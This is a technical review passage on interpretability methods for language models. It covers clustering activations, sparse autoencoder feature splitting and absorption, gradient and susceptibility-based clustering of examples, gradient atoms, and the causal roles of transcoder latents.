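Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each MFA had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for film genres. Adding regions made more of them narrow, although most of Llama's regions were still broad at 32,000.

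Many concepts covered several neighbouring regions. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions in a neighbourhood about emotions. A language model rated 61% of 670 regions as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% as sharing a theme with all three. A single region is therefore often too small to represent a concept, and how finely an MFA divides a concept depends partly on how many regions the researchers choose.

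### Testing regions on facts about cities

A shared theme doesn't show that the model uses a region. To test for use, Shafran and colleagues turned to a benchmark of interchange interventions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, collected cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. The task is to find a feature that carries one attribute and no others. Suppose a researcher proposes a feature for a city's continent. If the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" while the feature has its value for Tokyo, the answer should become "Asia". If it reads "People in Paris speak" with the same replacement, the answer should still be "French". The score is

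$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

where Cause is how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same.

Shafran and colleagues used three attributes of cities and a multiple-choice task in which the feature should encode the position of the right answer. They compared MFAs with SAEs and two supervised methods: masking, which learns which neurons to swap, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace to swap.

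| Task (scores in %) | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
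| Llama: multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on every task, and DAS beat the MFA on six of the eight. The MFA had some supervision here, since Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own training prompts and used labelled examples to choose which centroids and directions to swap.

They then repeated the test on Gemma with centroids alone. The scores for cities barely changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. So the choice of region captures most of the information the intervention requires for a city's continent, while the position of an answer depends on where the activation lies within a region. This is fairly good evidence that some clusters carry information the model uses, and that the clusters are too coarse for other variables.

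The steering results are harder to interpret. Shafran and colleagues steered with 250 random centroids or SAE latents at a time, and a language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. MFA centroids roughly doubled the median score of SAE latents in Gemma and improved on it by about a third in Llama, except at one layer. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher still. Moving an activation towards a centroid also overwrites whatever else the activation contained. At $\alpha=1$, it replaces the activation with the average for a set of contexts. The text would be expected to resemble those contexts, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model uses the region as a unit.

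### When an SAE latent splits

SAEs allow several latents to be active at once, so they can represent combinations that would each need a separate cluster in K-means. The inputs that activate a latent can still change with the number of latents in the SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three responded to base64, and with 16,384, many more did. They called this feature splitting.

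A split like this isn't necessarily wrong, since the finer latents here revealed differences in what the model predicts. One of the three latents preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that encode readable text. The digit latent also gave less support to a digit as the next token, which makes sense because the model's tokeniser would normally have joined two digits into one token.

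Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. However, the splits they observed didn't form a tidy tree, because latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

### When one latent absorbs another

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more harmful kind of splitting. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and looked for the SAE latents involved. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" because it was active on most such words, but it was inactive on "short". A latent that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

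Two ablations showed that the "short" latent had absorbed the more general property of starting with S. Ablating the latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Chanin and colleagues had also used a linear classifier to find a "starts with S" direction. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along it, ablating the rest had little effect. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the classifier's as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

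This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty, just as using one latent for "blue square" does compared with using separate latents for "blue" and "square". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only if a more general one did, the general feature's latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became a sum of both features' directions.

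Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Such a latent activates on something like "words that start with S, except 'short' and a few others", which matches no property the model is likely to compute. The ablations suggest that the model uses one direction for the first letter of all these words, so treating the two latents as separate features would wrongly split that property. Absorption could also mislead someone who relied on a latent to detect bias or deception, because the latent might fail to activate in the cases that another latent had absorbed.

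*HiPACE* (2026) gives a bound that predicts when absorption occurs in artificial hierarchies of features, and the bound held across a wide range of settings. Some types of SAE reduced absorption, while others made it worse. The directions of the latents also showed relations between general and specific features that were not visible in the latents' patterns of activity, so the dictionary may still contain traces of the hierarchy even when the activating inputs are misleading.

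### Tiling a curve

SAEs also split features when a concept varies continuously along a curve. Suppose activations for the time of day lie on a circle of radius 1, which two coordinates can fully describe. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time, each latent has to cover a short arc of the circle. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the largest squared error is $\sin^2(180°/n)$, which is 0.5 for four latents, 0.15 for eight and 0.02 for twenty-four. Each added latent improves the reconstruction a little, even though the circle contains no new feature.

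Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this tiling in ordinary SAEs trained on a circle. A manifold here is a curve or a curved surface. They worried that SAEs could spend most of their latents on a few common manifolds and miss rarer features. In their model, the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features that an SAE with $N$ latents discovers grows only as

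$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, ten times as many latents find only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features because a single manifold took up so many of the latents. Michaud and colleagues left open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well, their SAEs no longer tiled the manifold.

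In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for days, years, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B lie on curved shapes. When they moved an activation smoothly from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. The model therefore seems to use the shape.

They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. The SAEs spread each shape over many overlapping latents. This falls between the ideal, where a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and is active together, and the opposite extreme, where each latent covers its own patch. Among the latents that represented years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) found related effects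 in 844 SAEs from two Gemma models, where the dimension and curvature of the activations helped predict how reconstruction error varied between layers.

If the model has one mechanism that works with position on a curve, it is a mistake to treat each patch of the curve as a separate feature. Bhalla and colleagues tried to group the latents that belong to the same curve. Grouping latents with similar directions didn't work, because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Grouping them by when they are active worked better, especially with a statistical model that estimates whether each pair of latents tends to occur together or to exclude each other. This correctly grouped the latents for colours, days and temperature. The researchers still call it a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups. It also relies only on patterns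 of activity, without interventions.

### SAEs with random parts

Researchers usually judge a whole dictionary by its average scores on standard tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary can score well without finding the right features. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

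Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real activations they handicapped the SAEs instead. In one version they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each latent, and trained the directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. These are the scores for one type of SAE at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

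| Version | Explained variance | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match the trained ones. They also had a language model describe each latent and predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for trained latents and 88% for soft-frozen ones.

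The two versions with fully frozen parts explained far less variance than the trained SAEs and, at this layer, were also worse at editing, so "match" is too strong a word for them. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen version came closest to the trained SAEs, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with another direction that it has learned. For two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coinciding with a given feature, but it can still have a substantial cosine with one. When they tightened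 the limit to 0.95, which allows a learned cosine of about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.55 when the directions couldn't move at all. A modest amount of learning may therefore account for much of the soft-frozen version's success.

Some of the closest matches between trained and handicapped SAEs are also weak evidence about SAEs. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, both kinds scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing. An intervention that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail every test of Cause and pass every test of Iso. Near that level, the scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

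The criticism of the tests is still valid. A dictionary with random directions was nearly as good as a trained one at finding a concept with a single latent, probably because some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Reconstruction separated the versions best, but it is also unreliable. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited computing power, reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while SAEs trained from different random starts are hardly more alike than random dictionaries. Two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well but contain different directions can't both be the correct list of the units the model uses.

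An older control by Bricken and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. This suggests that the trained transformer's activations have more structure than the text alone would give them. The control didn't test whether an SAE divides that structure the same way the model does.

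Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, which seems right. High scores on these tests don't establish that a dictionary has found the model's own units. To support that claim, the dictionary should at least clearly beat its frozen versions on the same test. Evidence about a particular latent can be much stronger than evidence about a dictionary. The ablations on "short" linked one direction to one behaviour, and they would be just as informative if the rest of the dictionary were random.

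## Can examples be grouped by how the model computes them?

K-means and SAEs work on the activations of one layer, so they can group two examples that the model handles differently in later layers. Some researchers instead group examples by how changing the model's weights affects its predictions. An example is usually a passage of text and the token that comes next. If two predictions depend on the same weights, changing those weights should affect both.

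### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjectured that language models learn a long list of separate skills, such as retrieving a fact or continuing a numbered list. They called each skill a quantum. Their method for finding these skills in a trained model, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, starts by computing a gradient for each example:

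$$g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token $y_i$ a lower probability. The gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The method takes the cosine $C_{ij}$ between each pair of gradients and converts it to an angular similarity, $1-\arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$, which lies between 0 and 1. Spectral clustering then treats these similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

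Michaud and colleagues use gradient similarity as a proxy for similarity of mechanism, which they describe as crude. They reason that if a model uses the same module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's weights should be alike, while those for irrelevant modules should be close to zero.

A model with two adjustable weights shows what can go wrong. One weight belongs to a module that steps to the next item in a familiar sequence, and the other to a module that detects repeated text. Suppose there are three examples:

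- After "Monday, Tuesday,", the model predicts "Wednesday". The gradient is $(1, 0)$.
- In a text that has already mentioned "the red door", the model reads "the red" and predicts "door". The gradient is $(0, 1)$.
- After headings for "Chapter 1" and "Chapter 2", the model reads "Chapter" and predicts "3". This takes both modules, and the gradient is $(0.8, 0.6)$.

The chapter example has an angular similarity of 0.80 to the weekday example and 0.70 to the door example, while those two have a similarity of 0.50 to each other. With two clusters, the chapter example joins the weekday example, and a researcher would probably label the pair "continuing a sequence". A reader couldn't tell from that label that ablating the module for repeated text would also impair the model's prediction of the chapter number. With three clusters, the chapter example looks like a third skill, although the model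 has only two modules.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each token depends on a single skill, though they think this is probably unrealistic. They call such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. The loss on a monogenic token should fall only once, at the size where models first acquire the skill. When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute.

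They applied the method to Pythia-70M, using 10,000 tokens. To make the assumption more plausible, they kept only tokens to which the model assigned a probability above about 90%. When they used 400 clusters, many but not all were coherent. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but one contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, whatever the number was.

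They also tried the method on an artificial problem with 500 known subtasks, where every example belongs to one subtask. On average, gradients were more alike for examples from the same subtask than for examples from different subtasks. But the cluster sizes didn't match the subtasks' known frequencies, so the clustering step can distort the groups even when its main assumption holds.

### What makes two gradients similar?

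The gradient of a single weight matrix shows what the method compares. Suppose the matrix turns an activation $a$ into $Wa$, and let $\delta$ be the sensitivity of the loss to each number in the result. The gradient for $W$ is then $\delta a^\top$, and for two examples at a single position,

$$\langle \delta_1 a_1^\top,\; \delta_2 a_2^\top \rangle = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)(a_1 \cdot a_2).$$

The two gradients normally point in similar directions only if the examples have similar inputs to the matrix and the loss depends on the matrix's output in a similar way. Two examples can use the same matrix and have unrelated gradients because their inputs to it differ.

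Michaud and colleagues mention in passing that, in early experiments, their method had trouble clustering together tokens that the model could predict by induction. Induction means finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and copying what came next. They left these very common tokens out. Induction is among the best-studied mechanisms in language models, so splitting up its examples looks like a mistake. The formula could explain this, because when the same attention head copies "door" in one text and "Paris" in another, the activations it copies may have little in common.

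The formula also helps explain why most clusters predict a single token. At the model's output, $\delta = p - e_y$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If two examples have the same correct token, the cosine between their output $\delta$ vectors is at least 0.5, however the model arrived at its predictions. Michaud and colleagues excluded the gradients of the input and output matrices, partly because these might reflect the tokens more than the computation. But the sensitivities in every earlier layer are derived from the one at the output, so some bias towards grouping examples by their correct token probably remains.

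### A circuit for every cluster

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) made clustering the first step of a largely automatic pipeline. They took examples from a large collection of text, again using tokens that Pythia-70M predicts confidently and leaving out those it could copy. They tried clustering by gradients, activations, SAE latents, and the estimated effects of activations or latents on the prediction. For gradients, they used up to 100,000 examples, compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers, and grouped the results with K-means.

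The second step looks for a circuit in each cluster. If $a$ is the activity of an SAE latent, its effect on an example is

$$m(x \mid do(a=0)) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log P(y \mid x),$$

which is how much the loss rises when a researcher sets the latent to zero. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects with gradients, added them up over the positions in each text and averaged them over the cluster. Latents with a large enough average effect went into the circuit, together with the important connections between them. This produced thousands of circuits.

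Circuit analysis contradicted the initial impression that two clusters each represented a single mechanism. In one cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. Its circuit begins with latents for verbs that often take an infinitive, then divides into two routes, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and one for objects that come before "to", as in "asked us to". The routes don't fully join before the output. If we count them as separate mechanisms, the cluster wrongly merges them, although its members share the first stage.

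The other cluster contains the next item in numbered sequences, and its circuit resembles the chapter example. Some latents map many different numbers and letters to the next one. Others are narrower, and might respond only when the text before an earlier "3" appears again. Together they predict "4". Marks and colleagues describe both clusters as unions of distinct mechanisms. Finer clusters could separate the routes to "to", since those are alternatives, but no division of the examples could separate the two steps of counting, because they work together on the same prediction.

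The pipeline revealed these cases because it traced a circuit after clustering. It could still miss others because it averages effects over each cluster. Suppose ablating a latent raises the loss by 2 on a tenth of a cluster's examples and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.2, below the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.4 that Marks and colleagues used to draw these two circuits, so a mechanism used only on those examples would be missing from the circuit. One could instead trace a circuit for each example and then cluster the examples by their edge attributions. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on hand-built grammar tasks, but they call evaluating the automatic clusters and circuits an open problem.

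### Susceptibilities

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, compare examples by a different response. Most of them work at Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change to the weights. Gordon and colleagues instead sample many altered copies of the model, favouring copies with low loss and weights close to the trained ones. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, and an example with context $x$ and next token $y$, the susceptibility is

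$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights of an altered copy, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the example and $L$ is the average loss over all text. The term $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only the weights of $C$ change. The covariance measures whether the loss on an example rises more or less than average when the component gets worse. To first order, it also estimates how the component would respond if the example became slightly more common in the data.

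For instance, suppose three equally likely alterations of one head raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2 units. If an example doesn't depend on that head, its loss stays the same, so $\ell_{xy}-L$ changes by 0, −1 and −2. The covariance is −2/3 and the susceptibility is 2/3. If another example's loss rises three times as fast as the average, $\ell_{xy}-L$ changes by 0, 2 and 4, and its susceptibility is −4/3.

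Repeating this for every component gives each example a response profile, which for Pythia-14M is a list of 32 numbers. The profile contains some causal information because changing a component's weights is an intervention. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that changing the weights has exactly the same effect on the prediction as replacing the component's output with what the altered weights produce. A profile can therefore show which heads matter for an example, but not what those heads compute.

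### Shared patterns and missing distinctions

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by decomposing the data into simpler patterns, which they call modes. The data can be thought of as a table with a column for each context and a row for each possible next token, where each cell gives the probability of that token in that context. A singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum of modes, each of which pairs a set of contexts with a set of continuations.

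The toy example has three contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third. The table of contexts and their continuations has two patterns. One is a weighted average of the two continuations, and the other contrasts capitalised words with new lines. The third context has no weight on the contrast.

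The response profile of an example is then

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

The weight $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how far context pattern $\alpha$ and continuation pattern $\beta$ account for $y$ following $x$, and it depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every example.

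Two examples can have similar profiles because they follow similar patterns in the data, or because the model doesn't respond to the pattern that separates them. A simplified version of the full-stop example, without the constant $\bar\chi$, shows the second case. The capitalised word has weights of 1 on the shared pattern and 1 on the contrast, and the new line has weights of 1 and −1. If the model responds to the shared pattern with $(2,0)$ and to the contrast with $(0,3)$, the profiles are $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$, which are far apart. A model that hasn't learned the contrast responds to it with $(0,0)$, so both profiles are $(2,0)$.

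A group of the second kind may still be correct. If the model makes the same guess in the same way after every full stop, one mechanism produces both predictions. But a reader who saw only the coherent examples in a cluster might credit the model with a skill it lacks. Michaud and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only tokens that the model predicts well, since a model may have no mechanism for a prediction it gets wrong. Gordon and colleagues sampled text without this restriction.

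Text contains far more than 32 patterns, so the formula must also give some different combinations of patterns the same 32 numbers, even if the model responds to every pattern. Two computations that depend on the same heads to the same degree would have identical profiles, and grouping them would be a wrong merge. Profiles can still separate some mechanisms that outputs can't. If a network stored some leap years in one head and tested divisibility by four in another, the profiles for the two methods could differ even though the answer was always "leap year".

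### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues computed profiles for 60,000 examples from each of 13 collections of text, 780,000 in all, and linked each example to its 45 nearest neighbours. They looked for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's links that lead outside it. Their algorithm starts a random walk at one example and ranks the others by how often the walk reaches them. It cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest, removes the examples above the cut and starts again elsewhere. It excludes the dense middle of the data as well as isolated points. The 510 clusters had 976 members on average, so they covered only about 64% of the examples.

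Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fall into different clusters, as do opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the examples.

Gordon and colleagues interpret the separate clusters for one token as a sign of different computational mechanisms. That is plausible, but the surrounding text also differs between a multiplication and a word in italics, and this difference could explain the clusters. A stronger test would be to ablate the heads that matter most for one use and check whether the model still handles the other.

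The clusters depend on how the weights are sampled. In a control experiment, Gordon and colleagues altered the heads' weights with random noise, without favouring low loss. They found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters.

The comparison with SAEs is less informative. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an SAE latent, meaning that the latent was unusually active on at least 80% of the examples tested. The SAEs came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues caution against giving this rate much weight, since an example belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several latents.

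In the full list of matches, four clusters for the word "and" match the same latent, so either the clusters split one feature or the latent covers several. Another latent matches clusters for a variable name in maths problems, a LaTeX command, part of an email address and a letter in the name of a computer function. These have little in common, so a match is weak evidence that a cluster and a latent identify the same mechanism.

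Gordon and colleagues also computed profiles with larger models, of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Members of a Pythia-14M cluster still tended to be neighbours, unlike randomly chosen examples. This is good evidence that the clusters aren't accidents of one small model. However, all the models learned from the same data, and they could respond to the same pattern through different mechanisms. Clustering examples by the larger models' profiles gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder or because larger models respond to more patterns at once.

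### Do responses track known mechanisms?

Induction provides a better test because researchers already know its circuit. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to link repeated text to the heads of the induction circuit. *Patterning* (2026) then reweighted training examples according to one of the main directions of variation in their profiles, which made the induction circuit form earlier or later. This connects the profiles to a known mechanism. But extra training on repeated text would probably speed up induction anyway, so the result doesn't show that all examples with similar profiles share a mechanism. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the approach to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

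Ji and colleagues raise a problem with the sampling itself. They studied Pythia-1B as it learned to match brackets, and had used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for this task. Under standard settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampled copies were no longer small variations on the trained model. When Ji and colleagues restrained the sampling enough to preserve the predictions, the results reflected only the restraint, not the loss.

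They therefore used a more direct measure of how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights. Changes in this measure between training stages had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's causal effect, and much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. They studied components rather than clusters of examples, and used a much larger model than Pythia-14M, so their results don't refute the 510 clusters. The results do suggest that anyone who computes susceptibilities should check how far the sampling has moved the model.

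*The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses similar sampling but compares examples directly by checking whether their losses rise and fall together across the altered copies of the model. This avoids reducing each example to a few numbers per component, but it doesn't identify which components the examples share.

### Gradient Atoms

An example that uses two skills doesn't fit in a single cluster, so some methods divide its response into parts. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering examples by how their loss changed during training could separate the digits of the answer, but it didn't find carrying, because examples with a carry made up at most 51% of any cluster. The researchers found carrying when they decomposed the changes in loss along different directions in weight space before clustering.

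Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, replaces clusters with sums. The method computes a gradient $g_i$ for each training document, compresses it, and rescales it so that a step in any direction changes the loss by about the same amount. Dictionary learning then approximates the result $\hat g_i$ as

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, d_j,$$

where most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero. Each $d_j$ is an atom, a direction of change in the weights that many documents share. With atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the chapter example becomes 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of the other, so it no longer has to belong to a single group.

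If enough documents combined the two skills in the same proportion, the sparsity penalty could favour a third atom, $(0.8, 0.6)$, just as it can favour a "blue square" latent in an SAE.

Rosser applied the method to Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, and looked for 500 atoms. Each atom has a coherence score, the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5 and 43 above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the others noise or overly broad mixtures. The most coherent atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as short factual answers, grammar correction and arithmetic, rather than to subjects such as history. Three of the top 50 atoms corresponded to grammar correction and five to code generation, so the dictionary may also have split some skills across several atoms.

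To test whether atoms affect behaviour, Rosser added scaled versions of five atoms to the model's weights, in both positive and negative directions and at five strengths. A simple text-matching program then counted how often each behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across all strengths.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
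|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input ("refusal") | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is the strongest result, since damage to the model is unlikely to produce more well-formed lists. The falls in other behaviours are harder to interpret because Rosser compared the altered models with the original, so we can't tell how much a random change of the same size would suppress each behaviour. The model also became incoherent when steered with the yes/no atom at high strengths. The refusal atom may combine several changes, since it also affected the length of answers and, at one setting, the model replied "Okay." to incomplete requests.

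Coherence didn't predict how well an atom steered the model. Bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence scores in the table but rose by far the most, while yes/no answers had the highest score and rose by only 12 points. Similar gradients among documents and control over a behaviour are separate kinds of evidence, and neither shows that an atom corresponds to one mechanism. In the two-weight model, a step along $(0.8, 0.6)$ would change the chapter prediction strongly, although it alters two modules. Parameter decomposition addresses this by trying to divide the weights themselves into separate mechanisms.

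## Can features that look alike have different causal roles?

Researchers usually label a latent by the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. They find those tokens by multiplying the latent's direction by the model's output matrix, a method called the logit lens. This skips the later layers, so two latents can get the same label even if those layers use them differently.

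### Two latents for "green"

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two latents that look alike but have different causal roles. They asked a language model for the colour of grass, in one word, and it answered "Green". Both latents were active on the same token of the question, in similar middle layers. Both responded most strongly to code that mentions the colour green and promoted tokens related to green. Inhibiting one latent changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect on it.

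The two latents feed different latents in later layers. A connects to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, in which green is 00FF00. Some of these predict the next digits of a code, and others detect the syntax for setting a colour. B connects to latents for colour names in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". To test whether A matters when the model writes a hexadecimal code, Goel and colleagues asked the model for the hexadecimal value of green while inhibiting A. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

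So A does have a causal role, but on different prompts. Grouping latents by the texts that activate them or by the tokens they promote would wrongly merge A and B.

### Ranking a latent's downstream connections

Both latents belong to a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measure the direct connection from latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ with a virtual weight:

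$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} d_i^{\,\ell},\; e_j \Big\rangle.$$

Here $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes at layer $\ell$, the sum covers the layers between the two latents, and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ reads. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so some pairs have large virtual weights although they are never active together. Such weights are a form of interference and have no effect on ordinary text. To discount them, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation:

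$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{E[a_i a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Here $a$ is the activity of a latent, and $E$ is an average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the average activity of $i$ when $j$ is active, weighted towards tokens where $j$ is strongly active.

For example, suppose a latent for green has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a latent that promotes the word "green", and 2 to a latent for frisbee. The word-promoting latent is active at strength 1 on ten tokens in the sample, and the green latent is active at strength 4 on eight of them. The fraction is 3.2, so the adjusted weight is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. The green latent is never active on tokens where the frisbee latent is active, so the adjusted weight to the frisbee latent is 0.

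The adjustment also has problems. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights received high adjusted weights, because the ranking depends so heavily on co-activation. A high rank may therefore mean only that two latents respond to the same texts, which is a behavioural similarity. The measure also handles inhibition poorly and leaves out paths through attention heads. In a later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of interpretability papers, Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they had suggested, without further evidence, that the discounted weights were interference.

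Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a sapphire and examined three latents that all seemed related to blue. Judging by their connections and the texts that activated them, one was about colour in general, one was about the red, green and blue values used in code to specify colours, and one was about naming the colour blue. Of the three, only inhibiting the latent for naming blue changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

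To test this more widely, they collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike. In each group, only one latent changed the model's output on a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the one that mattered. If the right latent was ranked $r$ out of $n$, its normalised rank was $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

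| Information about each latent | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means an average position of 2.4, where guessing would give 3. The scores without downstream connections are close to guessing partly because Goel and colleagues chose latents whose activating texts and promoted tokens looked alike. The improvement from adding the connections is better evidence, but it comes from only ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

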